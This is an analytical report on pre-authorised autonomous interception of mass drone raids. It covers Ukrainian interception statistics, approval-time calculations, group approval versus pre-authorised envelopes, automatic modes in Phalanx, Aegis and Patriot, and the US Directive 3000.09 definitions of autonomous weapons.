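# Pre-authorised autonomous interception of mass drone attacks: limits, records and human oversight

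## Mass drone attacks and how air defence responds

Pre-authorised autonomous interception is a way of defending against many drones at once. A commander sets limits in advance, such as an area, a period and a class of target, and within them a defensive system may fire at incoming drones without a person approving each shot. Warships and missile batteries have had automatic firing modes for decades. The case for using such modes more widely rests on the size of recent drone raids, above all in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where hundreds of long-range drones may cross the border in a single night.

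Most drones used in mass attacks are one-way attack drones, small uncrewed aircraft that carry a warhead and destroy themselves on impact. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed. Russia builds its own versions, called Geran. Newer models have a jet engine instead of a propeller and fly much faster. Cheap decoys fly among the attack drones, mainly to draw fire.

### Saturation and swarms

A saturation attack involves so many objects at once that the defence cannot handle each of them in time. No fixed number of objects is enough to saturate every defence, because the threshold depends on how many arrive in a given period and how many the defence can handle in that period. Four drones may saturate the defences of a power station that has one gun, while forty may fail to saturate those of a city with several layers of radars, missiles and interceptors.

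In a coordinated swarm, drones exchange data and adjust to one another in flight, for instance by dividing targets among themselves. Press reports often use "swarm" more loosely, for any large raid. Drones with no link between them, flying separate routes programmed before launch, will also saturate a defence if enough of them arrive together. In that case, planners coordinate the attack in advance by choosing the routes and launch times.

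A decoy contributes to a mass drone attack by occupying a radar, an operator or a missile for a while, and it need not communicate with anything to do so. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the remaining two-fifths decoys. Militarnyi's *OSINT*, an article on the work of the open-source analyst Clément Molin, gives a similar share of 30–40% for spring 2026 and describes the decoys' purpose as overloading Ukrainian air defence.

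True swarming would still make the defender's position worse. In their chapter *Defensive Counter-Air Operations*, Schmidt and Pronk (2021), two air force officers at the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, called for analysis of which sensors could give an adequate picture of a large swarm flying close together.

### The scale of the raids

Ukraine shot down about 220 Shaheds in September and October 2022, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* (2026). In October 2026 it intercepted 4,455 propeller-driven attack drones and decoys, 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and 196 missiles of various types, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). Ukrainian forces also stopped more than 43,000 tactical drones that month. These figures cover only interceptions,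 so the number of launches was higher.

Launch counts come from several sources and differ slightly in what they cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, puts Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities in October 2025 at about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, or nearly 24 drones for every missile. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that publishes a monthly monitor of the air war, counted 7,717 long-range drones and missiles in May 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports about 2,500 drones in the week of 11 to 17 May.

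*Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that 6,421 drones were launched at Ukraine in November 2026 and 5,284 (82%) were downed. The number launched per night ranged from 96 to 707. Because the newsletter counts only overnight raids, its totals are lower than the ministry's. It takes its interception figures from the Ukrainian Air Force's daily reports, so it is not an independent check on them.

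The average combines drone types with very different interception rates. Ukraine downed about 73% of jet-powered drones in November and 89% of the rest, according to Owl Insight. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives rates of 77% and 91% for one week late that month, when some 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones got through. The defence had improved since September, when it stopped about 55% of more than 2,730 jets, according to President Zelensky in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026). Both types flew against the same national defence in the same weeks, so the number of drones alone cannot explain the gap. Speed matters too, and a drone that gets through does not prove the defence was saturated, because it may have outrun whatever the defenders sent after it.

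Ukraine's raids on Russia appear to be larger still. According to *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), a tally of Defence Ministry reports by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, air defences shot down 118 drones a day at the start of 2026 and 537 a day in November, with a record of 1,441 in the night to 17 November. The ministry publishes only the number of drones it says it shot down, so nobody can calculate an interception rate from its reports. Owl Insight considers the figures heavily manipulated and points to footage of drones reaching their targets.

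A night's total, even if accurate, is a poor measure of saturation at any one place. The Russian ministry reported 1,198 drones over 18 regions in the night to 13 November. Spread evenly over twelve hours, that would be one drone per region about every eleven minutes, a pace that many defences could manage. The danger comes when drones arrive close together or are mixed with decoys and missiles. During October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, Russian forces kept changing routes and altitudes and combined attack drones with both. *Russian attacks kill 12, injure 82 across Ukraine over past day* (Rannou, 2026) reported that they launched 404 drones and 84 cruise missiles overnight on 20 November, as well as ballistic and hypersonic missiles. The defenders had to deal with slow and very fast objects in the same few hours, using much the same radars and crews.

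### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the use of force against one object, from the decision to fire to the result. Schmidt and Pronk describe the work around it with an American model in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" here means identify. In practice identification and tracking run side by side, because the way an object has flown so far helps to show what it is. If the "target" step is split into a decision and a choice of weapon, the sequence looks like this:

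1. A sensor detects an object. UNITED24 Media describes several layers in Ukraine: an airborne radar with a range of 300–400 km, Giraffe ground radars that reach up to 100 km, and smaller RADA sets that track targets at 10–35 km. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying drones from distant ground radars, and acoustic and optical sensors help at short range. People do most of their work on this step beforehand, when they place the sensors and set the search areas. During a raid they can add sightings by hand.

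2. Software joins successive detections into a track, the system's running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. Hills and buildings interrupt tracks, and so do sudden turns, after which one drone may show up as two. An operator can merge duplicates and delete false tracks.

3. Software and crew identify the object. They compare the track with flight plans, transponder replies and the known behaviour of friendly and hostile aircraft, and an operator with a camera may be able to look. Schmidt and Pronk find this step especially difficult in peacetime because so many private drones are in the air. In wartime the defenders' own aircraft and interceptors share the sky with the attackers. The operator can confirm the label or change it.

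4. A person or the system decides whether to engage. The law and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire) govern the decision. Under per-target approval, a person authorises each engagement separately at this point. Under operator supervision, a person watches and can stop the engagement but need not approve it.

5. The system or its crew assigns an effector, meaning whatever is to stop the drone, such as a gun, a missile, an interceptor drone or a jammer. Software can rank the options by distance and remaining ammunition. A person can overrule the ranking, for example to save a scarce missile for a ballistic threat. Many defences take this step before the decision to engage, since some tracks that a radar can follow are out of reach of every weapon.

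6. The effector fires, on an order from the crew or from the software. What a person can do after that depends on the weapon. Nobody can call back a shell, but the pilot of a remotely steered interceptor drone can turn it away while the radio link holds.

7. Sensors and crew assess the result. The outcome may be an all-clear, another shot or a warning to the site under threat. Another shot is a fresh use of force, and a person may approve or stop it as in the fourth step, unless the weapon repeats its attack by itself.

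A defence can run out of capacity at almost any of these points. The radar may lose tracks in a dense group, the operator may face a queue of requests, or the launchers may be empty. Automatic firing reduces the demand on the operator's attention, but it doesn't help a radar that cannot tell two drones apart, and it may empty the launchers sooner.

### What stops a drone

Effectors differ in reach, cost per shot and how long they take from order to effect. Surface-to-air missiles have the longest reach among ground-based weapons, tens of kilometres or more for a large system such as the American Patriot. At several times the speed of sound, a missile covers 30 km in under a minute. UNITED24 Media puts the price of a PAC-3, one of the missiles that Patriot fires, at $5 million, fifty times its $100,000 figure for a Shahed. Long range is also less useful against low-flying drones because, as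 Schmidt and Pronk point out, the farther a missile has to travel, the more likely terrain is to hide the target before it arrives, which wastes the missile.

Fighter aircraft can fly to the drones, but they need time to take off and find them. Ukraine's F-16s have shot down well over 1,000 one-way attack drones since 2024, according to Justin Bronk's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, a September 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. These interceptions have used up much of the jets' flying life, and the air force is seriously short of air-to-air missiles. Bronk concludes that regular drone patrols are not a sustainable use of frontline fighters, and proposes cheaper armed jet trainers with a second crew member to work the sensors.

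Ukraine is using interceptor drones to address the cost problem. These small aircraft ram the attacker or explode beside it, at a small fraction of the price of a Patriot missile. Their combat sorties rose by nearly 55% between February and March 2026, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types, according to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones. RUSI puts the Geran-4's cruising speed at 350–500 km/h, about as fast as some of the newest interceptors. *Ukrainian defence tech firm Yartura launches high-speed Dancer 4.5.0 interceptor*, a manufacturer's press release that sUAS News published in 2026, gives one of these interceptors a top speed of about 450 km/h and a range of 30 km, which takes four minutes to cover at that speed. An interceptor with so little advantage in speed cannot catch a jet drone in a long chase from behind,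 so its crew has to launch it early and ahead of the target.

Guns reach a few kilometres at most. Their ammunition is cheap and reaches its target within seconds, which suits them to the last layer of defence around a single site. Ukraine also sends them out on trucks with mobile fire groups. But a single gun covers only a small area, and Ukraine is a large country with many sites to protect.

Jammers disrupt the radio signals that a drone uses for control or navigation. They have a short range and act almost instantly, and each use costs almost nothing once the equipment is in place. Schmidt and Pronk note that an attack on the control link can defeat a drone's mission without destroying the aircraft. But jamming doesn't stop a drone that needs no outside signal, and a drone that loses its way still comes down somewhere unpredictable.

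### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually sort them by the human's place in "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A system with a person in the loop waits for approval before each engagement (per-target approval, as used above). A system with a person on the loop acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it (operator supervision). A system with people out of the loop acts without anyone able to intervene.

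American policy uses a different test. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons since 2012, the test is whether a system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted by CSIS. A supervised system also meets this test, because it does not need the supervisor to do anything.

Phrases such as "human in the loop" are useful but misleading, because they describe only the fourth step of the sequence and treat it as the whole of human control. The degree of human control can change even within a single engagement. According to the press release in sUAS News, Yartura's interceptor hands full control to its onboard software for the final approach, and if it misses, it calculates a new course and attacks again. A person may have approved the launch but have no part in the second attempt.

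The phrases also do not cover the software that prepares the decision. CSIS argues that software which fuses sensor data and assigns targets should count as part of the weapon, because the choice of what to strike increasingly happens there. An operator with two seconds to accept the software's target label and recommended shot is in the loop by any usual definition but has very little influence on the outcome.

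Planning is the largest omission. Schmidt and Pronk place part of the "find" step long before any drone appears, when intelligence about the expected threat is gathered, and they say that rules of engagement and the delegated right to fire must be in place beforehand. Two commanders, for example, might each run a gun system. One has switched it on for forty minutes over a stretch of sea closed to civil aircraft, against objects within a narrow band of speed and height. The other has left it running for a month beside an airport, against anything that flies fast. The airport's passengers are in far more danger, even though both systems have a human on the loop.

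## When approving each target becomes impossible

Leaving a gun in automatic mode makes sense only if its crew could not have approved the shots one at a time. The argument that crews sometimes cannot do so runs like this:

1. A person needs some minimum time to approve an engagement.
2. A saturation attack leaves less time than the approvals need.
3. No other measure, such as a better radar or a larger crew, closes the gap.
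4. So some engagements must go ahead without individual approval.

A defence that runs out of time can let the remaining drones through, so the word "must" also depends on a judgement about whether that is worse than hitting the wrong target. Few commanders would accept letting drones through at a power station with closed airspace around it, but they might next to a working airport, particularly as many of the drones are decoys.

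Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, made a similar argument at a symposium in Alabama in August 2025. According to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, he expected that swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm current defences. He wanted a system that could tell threats from other objects, identify them positively and "auto-select the right interceptor". "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said.

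The headline goes further than the quotes behind it. Software can select an interceptor while a person still decides whether to fire, and the statement that future defences should destroy drones without involving a human is the reporter's paraphrase. Gainey was also talking about a future problem. American forces could handle the attacks they faced in 2025, though they increasingly used expensive missiles to do it. He considered more sensors, intelligence and people more important than autonomy, which implies that other measures can close much of the gap.

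Defense One cites the Phalanx gun on American warships as a precedent. It detects fast incoming objects by radar and fires without human approval, but it operates at sea, where bystanders are rare. For use on land, the US Marine Corps began training with MADIS, a mobile system that combines radar, cameras, a jammer, missiles and a 30 mm gun. The company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make MADIS more autonomous.

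### How many approvals fit

A short formula gives the number of engagements that one operator can approve before it is too late:

approvals per operator = (detection distance / drone speed − interceptor flight time) / seconds per approval

The time from detection until the drone arrives is its distance divided by its speed. The interceptor's flight time must be subtracted from this, because an approval is useless if the interceptor arrives after the drone. The result must be rounded down to a whole number.

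Suppose a radar detects 40 drones at once, 10 km away, an interceptor needs 60 seconds to reach its target, and each approval takes 10 seconds. These figures are illustrative. At 185 km/h, roughly the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed, the drones arrive after about 195 seconds. That leaves 135 seconds for approvals. Each operator can approve 13 engagements in that time, so four operators can cover all 40 drones. At 450 km/h, a plausible speed for a jet-powered drone, they arrive after 80 seconds. That leaves 20 seconds, enough for each operator to approve two engagements, so the defence needs 20 operators.

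The drones in the second case are 2.4 times as fast but require five times as many operators, because the interceptor's flight takes the same 60 seconds out of a much smaller total. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that jet drones can cut the time mobile fire groups have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. The news agency УНН gives the same figures in *Реактивні БПЛА росіян роблять мобільні групи ППО України малоефективними* (2026), crediting The Times, so the two reports may well share a source. A similar effect may explain why the time falls tenfold when no jet Shahed is ten times as fast as the old model. If a gun crew needs a fixed time to hear the drone, find it and aim, a faster drone removes most of the time left after that. Six seconds is less than a single approval takes in the example, and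 the crew also has to shoot in that time.

The next table keeps the speed at 450 km/h and varies only the distance at which the radar detects the 40 drones.

| Detection distance | Time until arrival | Time left for approvals | Approvals per operator | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 km | 64 s | 4 s | 0 | no number is enough |
| 10 km | 80 s | 20 s | 2 | 20 |
| 15 km | 120 s | 60 s | 6 | 7 |
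| 20 km | 160 s | 100 s | 10 | 4 |
| 30 km | 240 s | 180 s | 18 | 3 |

Ten extra kilometres of warning thus have the same effect as sixteen extra operators. With two kilometres less warning, approving each target becomes impossible, however many operators are on duty.

Faster approvals appear to help just as much. At 450 km/h and a detection distance of 10 km, ten operators are enough if each approval takes five seconds, and four are enough if it takes two. But any number of operators can look sufficient if approvals are assumed to be so short that they become a formality, so the calculation should use the shortest time in which an operator could notice that something is wrong with a track and refuse. That time will vary with the display, the operator's training and the hour of the night, and a force would have to measure it in exercises.

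The formula also assumes the worst case, in which all the drones appear at once. If the same 40 drones came 15 seconds apart, over ten minutes, a single operator who took 10 seconds for each could keep up. In other respects the formula is too generous, because it allows for interception right above the protected site and assumes that every interceptor hits. If the interception has to happen at least 2 km out, only 4 of the 20 seconds in the 450 km/h case remain, which is too short for an approval. If the interceptor misses in that case, there is no time for a second 60-second flight.

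Automatic firing saves only the seconds that approvals would have taken. Jet Shaheds can reach 600 km/h, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Can Hit 600 KM/H*. At that speed a drone covers 10 km in 60 seconds, which is exactly the interceptor's flight time, so even an interceptor fired at the instant of detection would reach the drone only as the drone reached its target. The case for doing without approvals therefore applies only when there is time for the interceptor to fly but not for everyone to approve first. If there is time for both, the defence does not need autonomy, and if there is too little time even for the flight, it needs a better radar and a faster interceptor.

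### What crews manage today

In Ukraine, people still fly many of the interceptors. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized more than 350,000 enemy UAVs* (2026) credits unmanned systems units, mobile fire groups and army aviation with shooting down 31,000 Shahed-type drones between January and late September 2026. People operate the weapons in all these units, but the total does not separate interceptor drones from guns and aircraft, or show how much of the flying the software did. UNITED24 Media's list of defences, published after the defence minister briefed journalists in October, included "teams operating interceptor drones". New crews were still joining them. Militarnyi's *Fighters of the Freedom of Russia Legion Started Shooting Down Shaheds* (2026) reports that the Legion, a unit of Russians fighting for Ukraine, had just started to use interceptors.

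This defence, which relies heavily on crews, works well against slower drones. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the interception rate for ordinary Shaheds at 95% to 100%, depending on the weather. The November figures were lower, at around 90%, but at either rate the defence stops most propeller-driven drones, even during very large raids. For these drones, the claim that there is too little time to approve each shot is usually false.

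Jet drones are a harder test of whether people can approve each target. In *A war of drones*, the gap between launches and interceptions starts to widen in June 2026, when Russia began to use jets in large numbers. Drapatyi puts the interception rate for jets at 80%. Even against jets, piloted F-16s bring down 40% of the total. Interception rates do not show why a drone got through, so approval could be a serious problem at some sites or no problem at all.

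Results also vary widely between crews. The deputy commander of the Air Force, Pavlo Yelizarov, described a review of more than 300 interceptor crews, summarised in Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році*. Over a year, 170 of them had not shot down a single Shahed, and only 66 had shot down more than ten. In one region, 24 of the 28 crews had shot down none. An Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that many crews were new and still learning, and that experienced units did far better. According to Delo.ua, results also depend on sensors, communications and coordination between units, so faster approval would not help a crew that never receives a usable track.

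When people fly the interceptors, approving each target adds little to their work. A pilot who takes 10 seconds to decide and then steers the interceptor for 60 seconds is busy for 70 seconds with each drone. In the example above, that pilot could stop two drones at 185 km/h or one at 450 km/h, so the defence would need 20 or 40 pilots, compared with 4 or 20 operators who only approve targets. Approval becomes the bottleneck only after software takes over the flying.

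Ukraine is short of people, so it is trying to let one person run several drones or ground robots. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a unit that puts a whole raid of five bomber drones under one operator. People can choose the bombers' targets before take-off, but a person who launched five interceptors in the same way would have to judge five fast-moving tracks within a few seconds of each other.

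### Other ways to close the gap

Earlier detection has the largest effect in the formula, and small radars that Ukraine already uses can reach the 20 km that would bring the 450 km/h case back to four operators. But it is difficult to have such radars everywhere. Ukraine is so large that its radar coverage is "far from complete", according to UNITED24 Media, although allies share data from their own reconnaissance aircraft. Cheap acoustic sensors fill some of the gaps, but jet drones may get past some of them with a silent final approach, according to an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reported in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026). The warning also has to reach the crew. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that some air defence units were already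 stopping about 80% of jet drones in October, but that restrictions on American satellite services threatened this progress. An operator who uses the extra time to approve early may also do so on weaker evidence, because a track at 30 km is usually less certain than one at 10 km.

Adding operators is simple but expensive. Twenty people per shift means sixty for round-the-clock cover of one site, before allowing for leave and illness, and most of them would spend most nights waiting. They need training, and they need software that divides the tracks among them so that two people don't approve the same drone while another goes unexamined. More operators cannot help once the time left to intercept a drone is shorter than the time one approval takes.

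A third possibility is one approval for a whole group. The operator looks at eight tracks that fly as a group, at the same speed and from the same direction, and approves all eight engagements together. If the 40 drones came in five such groups and each group took 10 seconds to approve, three operators would be enough at 450 km/h. If each group took 20 seconds because there is more to check, five would be enough, which is far fewer than twenty. A person still looks at every track, at least briefly, before the system engages it.

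The drawback of group approval is that one mistake covers the whole group. If the software mislabels one track in a hundred, and the errors are independent, a group of eight contains at least one wrong label about 8% of the time. An operator who sees seven obvious drones may not look hard at the eighth. A raid that comes from many directions, with missiles mixed in, may also not form groups that anyone can understand at a glance. Tracks may join or leave a group after the operator has approved it, so the system needs a rule for new tracks, and the safe one is to leave them out until someone looks at them.

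That rule marks the boundary between group approval and a pre-authorised envelope. An operator who approves a group is deciding about particular objects already on the screen. An approval that covers anything entering a certain area in the next ten minutes applies to objects nobody has yet seen, so it is an envelope, whatever its label in the interface. If a defence shifts from group approval to an envelope during a raid, the envelope lacks the preparation a commander would have given it.

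Jamming avoids the queue because one transmission can affect every drone in range, but it may also disrupt the defender's own interceptors, other people's radios and civilian navigation nearby. It is also becoming less effective, partly because some drones trail a fibre-optic cable and have no control signal to jam. These now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). A cable suits a short-range drone near the front much better than a Shahed that flies hundreds of kilometres, but long-range drones can do without a signal in other ways. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi explains why electronic warfare may lose its effect against drones that use AI to home in on a target. Such a drone does not need its operator during the final approach, which is when a site's own jammer would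 reach it.

Shelters and protective walls reduce the harm a drone does when it arrives, which makes it more acceptable not to intercept an uncertain track. Building them takes money, and taking shelter interrupts work and sleep. A family with 80 seconds' warning may not get downstairs, but if the authorities sound the alarm much earlier, they will sound it for many drones that turn away. Shelters also protect people better than infrastructure, and Fenbert describes Russia's current winter campaign as an assault on energy facilities. A wall can keep fragments off a transformer but may not protect it from a direct hit.

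The alternatives are more useful together than alone. With detection at 15 km instead of 10, and five groups instead of 40 separate tracks, one operator could approve everything in the 450 km/h case with 10 seconds to spare. A commander who claims that individual approval is impossible should show that such combinations fail at the site. That is easy to show where the radar cannot detect drones beyond 8 km, for example because of hills, and the drones fly at 450 km/h, but it would be much harder at a site with good radar that faces only propeller-driven drones.

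### How well software allocates defenders

If people cannot approve each engagement, software has to decide which interceptor goes after which drone. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, tested one way of doing this in simulation. Their defence has no human in it. A central computer receives the radar's position estimates, each with a margin of error, and repeats the same cycle in every short time window:

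1. It gives each detected attacker a score for urgency. The score rises with the attacker's closeness to the protected zone, the shortness of its remaining flight time and the estimated probability that it will get in. It also rises if the attacker appears to be a hub in the swarm's communications, which the computer infers from how close the attackers are to one another.
2. It predicts the scores a short time ahead and combines them with the current ones.
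3. It assigns defenders to attackers, at most one to one, and favours urgent attackers and quick interceptions.
4. It lets a defender change targets only if the gain is large enough, since a defender that keeps turning around catches nothing.

The paper proves two guarantees. Once the radar has detected an attacker, the expected wait for the first capture is at most 1/p windows, where p is the lowest probability that an engagement succeeds within a window. There is also a limit on the expected time to stop every attacker. For A attackers and a smaller number of defenders D, the expected number of windows after first detection is at most

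(A − D) / (ΘD) + (1 + ln D) / Θ

Here Θ is p multiplied by the lowest share of possible engagements that the defence carries out. The first term covers the phase when attackers outnumber defenders and the number of attackers falls at a steady rate. The second covers the rest, when that number falls by a constant proportion. For ten attackers and six defenders, the limit is about 7 windows if Θ is 0.5 and about 22 if it is 0.155, the value Pandey and Muniraj estimated from their standard runs.

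A finite time may still be too long. With degraded sensing, the estimate of Θ fell to 0.001, which puts the limit at nearly 3,500 windows, while the simulated attacks lasted 150 to 200. The formula also covers only the time needed to catch every attacker, so some could still reach the protected zone first. The proofs assume that in every window after detection the defence has at least one engagement with a real chance of success, but a saturated defence may have none.

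In the main simulations, six defenders faced ten attackers. They intercepted 99.9% of the attackers in 5,000 runs with perfect sensing and 85.6% in 5,000 runs with uncertain sensing. The lower rate is poor for a site where a single hit is unacceptable. If each attacker independently has an 85.6% chance of being stopped, the defence stops all ten only about 21% of the time. Similarly, no attacker got through in 23% of a separate set of 100 runs with slightly different settings.

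Those runs also compared simpler versions of the method. When a greedy rule replaced the best overall assignment, the share of runs without a breach fell from 23% to 7%. Removing the forecast of breach probability did not change that share but cut the computing time for a whole run from 2.6 seconds to 0.4. Ranking by time alone did about as well as the full score. So a good assignment matters a great deal, but these runs showed no clear benefit from the more elaborate parts of the ranking. Even the slowest version runs on an ordinary laptop processor far faster than any operator could approve the same decisions.

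The simulated defenders had advantages that real ones lack. They could fly at 3.5 units per step against at most 1 for the attackers, whereas the newest Ukrainian interceptors are about as fast as a jet-powered Geran. Their links to the central computer were secure and reliable. All the attackers were real, with no decoys or friendly aircraft among them, so the software never had to decide whether a track was a lawful target. The results therefore provide little evidence about the danger of unapproved shots. They do support Gainey's preference for more sensors, since uncertain sensing alone turned an almost perfect defence into a leaky one.

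Pandey and Muniraj's method would allow a person to approve each engagement, though they did not test this. The operator would have to approve each attacker as a target, whichever defender was assigned to it, because approval for a specific pairing would lapse each time the software reassigned the defender. The urgency ranking could also show operators which drones to consider first. With 40 drones at 450 km/h, detected at 10 km, four operators have time to approve eight engagements, and a good ranking would put the eight most dangerous drones at the top. The system can fire on the other 32 only if a commander has authorised it beforehand.

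## What it means to authorise an engagement in advance

Authorising those 32 engagements in advance means deciding about drones that nobody has seen yet. A commander who sets up a pre-authorised envelope approves a description rather than a specific target. The description might cover any aircraft within a certain range of speed and height, over a certain stretch of coast, before four in the morning. The system then fires at whatever matches it.

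A description never fully captures what the commander intends to hit. Suppose a commander who wants to stop attack drones authorises fire on anything flying below 1,000 metres at 150 to 250 km/h over that coast. A rescue helicopter that strays into the area fits the description. Shooting at it would be within the limits, but it would be an unintended engagement because the commander never meant to hit a helicopter. An operator approving each target might make the same mistake but would have a chance to notice it.

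### Five ways to permit a shot

Pre-authorisation is easy to confuse with other kinds of permission. The main differences are what the person knows when giving permission and what remains undecided afterwards.

| Form of permission | What the person knows | What the person decides | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-target approval | One track on the screen, with its label and recent path | Whether to engage this object | Technical details of the shot |
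| Approval of a particular group | Several tracks on the screen | Whether to engage these objects | The order and timing of the shots |
| Pre-authorised envelope | The expected threat, the place and the usual traffic there | What class of object the system may engage, where and until when | Whether a given object matches, which the software works out |
| Standing rule of engagement | The general situation, the law and government policy | In what circumstances the force may fire | Whether to fire in each case, which another person or an envelope has to settle |
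| Mine | The place and who is likely to pass | Where to lay it and what sets it off | Who or what actually sets it off |

A standing rule of engagement may also apply for months to targets nobody has seen, but it is normally an instruction to people, who have to interpret it. A rule that allows a gun crew to fire on aircraft showing hostile intent relies on the crew to recognise it. Software has no direct measure of intent, so a commander who wants a machine to act on the rule must replace intent with things a sensor can measure, such as speed, height and direction. These measurements don't fully capture intent, and the commander is responsible for judging whether they are adequate at a given place and time. The envelope must also be at least as narrow as the rule, because a commander cannot pre-authorise a shot that the rules would forbid an operator to approve.

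A less comfortable comparison is with a mine. Whoever lays one also decides in advance, about unknown targets, and leaves a mechanism to do the rest. A well-made envelope differs in having several limits instead of one trigger, a supervisor who can intervene and a time at which it ends. But these are design features, and a few mines have had some of them. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of the layer losing control of them, an early example of a time limit on a weapon that goes off without a further human decision. An air defence gun with one loose limit, no attentive supervisor and no end time would be much like a minefield. The gun in the earlier example, left running for a month beside an airport, comes close to this.

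### Automatic modes on ships and missile batteries

Switching a warship or missile battery to automatic mode gives advance permission of this kind. The three best-known American systems differ in how much of the decision they leave to the commander on the spot.

Phalanx, the naval gun that Defense One cites as a precedent, leaves its crew the least to decide. It entered service around 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the final two kilometres in under seven seconds, so the gun has its own radars and computer and can go from detection to firing by itself. It identifies targets by their motion, checking whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is within a certain range and whether it could hit the ship. Its engineers fixed most of these criteria. The gun does not query transponders to tell friend from foe. The crew decides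 when to load it, when to switch it on and which mode to use. In manual mode an operator must order the gun to fire, while in automatic mode the operator can only hold fire.

A test based on motion will pass anything that moves as a target would. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that confuse radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

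Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, gives the ship's commander much more to decide. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a software rule that links a description of a track to a response. The description may include identity, speed, height, distance and bearing, and the response may be an alert, a recommendation or a missile launch. The crew prepares doctrines for the threats it expects, and the commanding officer approves them and decides which to activate. In most modes a person must still act before the ship launches a missile. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, the system launches at any track that fits the active doctrine unless the crew vetoes that engagement or uses a switch that blocks all launches. Of the three systems, Aegis is the closest to a pre-authorised envelope, because a named officer sets the limits for a particular voyage and can change them when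 the situation changes.

Patriot lies in between. Staff enter the areas to defend, the corridors reserved for friendly aircraft and the criteria for classifying a track. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order each launch. In automatic mode, the battery engages tracks that meet the criteria while the crew watches and can hold fire. Crews have used automatic mode mainly against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for much deliberation. Even with crews watching, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

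These systems are a limited precedent for firing at slow drones over land. A ballistic missile follows a path that no civilian aircraft could fly, and a sea-skimming missile is far faster than anything else at that height, but a propeller-driven Shahed flies at about the speed of a light aircraft. Limits on speed and height exclude nearly every innocent object when the target is a missile, but far fewer when it is a slow drone, so a commander has to rely more on closed airspace, short authorisation periods and reliable identification.

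### The American definitions

The most detailed public rules on the subject are in Directive 3000.09, or in full the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). By the test quoted earlier, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. Three more definitions matter here:

- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one whose design lets operators intervene and end engagements, including after a failure of the weapon, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
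- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and guide the weapon, as long as the operator keeps the decision about what to engage.
- A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. "A general class of targets or a specific type of target" does not qualify.

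By these definitions, a system is semi-autonomous if a person approves each target or a particular group of targets. A pre-authorised envelope makes it autonomous, even if a supervisor watches constantly. Summaries often obscure this distinction, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) does when it contrasts autonomous weapons with supervised ones.

The directive defines an autonomous system as one that *can* select targets, and a semi-autonomous system as one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon may therefore fit both definitions if it is technically able to choose its targets but its owner intends never to let it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Altius, a drone made by Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but according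 to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to engage. For review, the directive classifies systems by intended use. A system counts as semi-autonomous only if its owner does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode, so a gun with an automatic mode reserved for emergencies counts as autonomous.

The same test helps with weapons that complete an attack by themselves. A homing missile can be semi-autonomous if crews use it in a way that makes it likely to find only the target the operator selected. Yartura's interceptor, which turns round and attacks again after a miss, would still be semi-autonomous if it went back to the same drone. If it picked another drone from the raid, it would be selecting its own target, which the operator's approval of the first would not cover.

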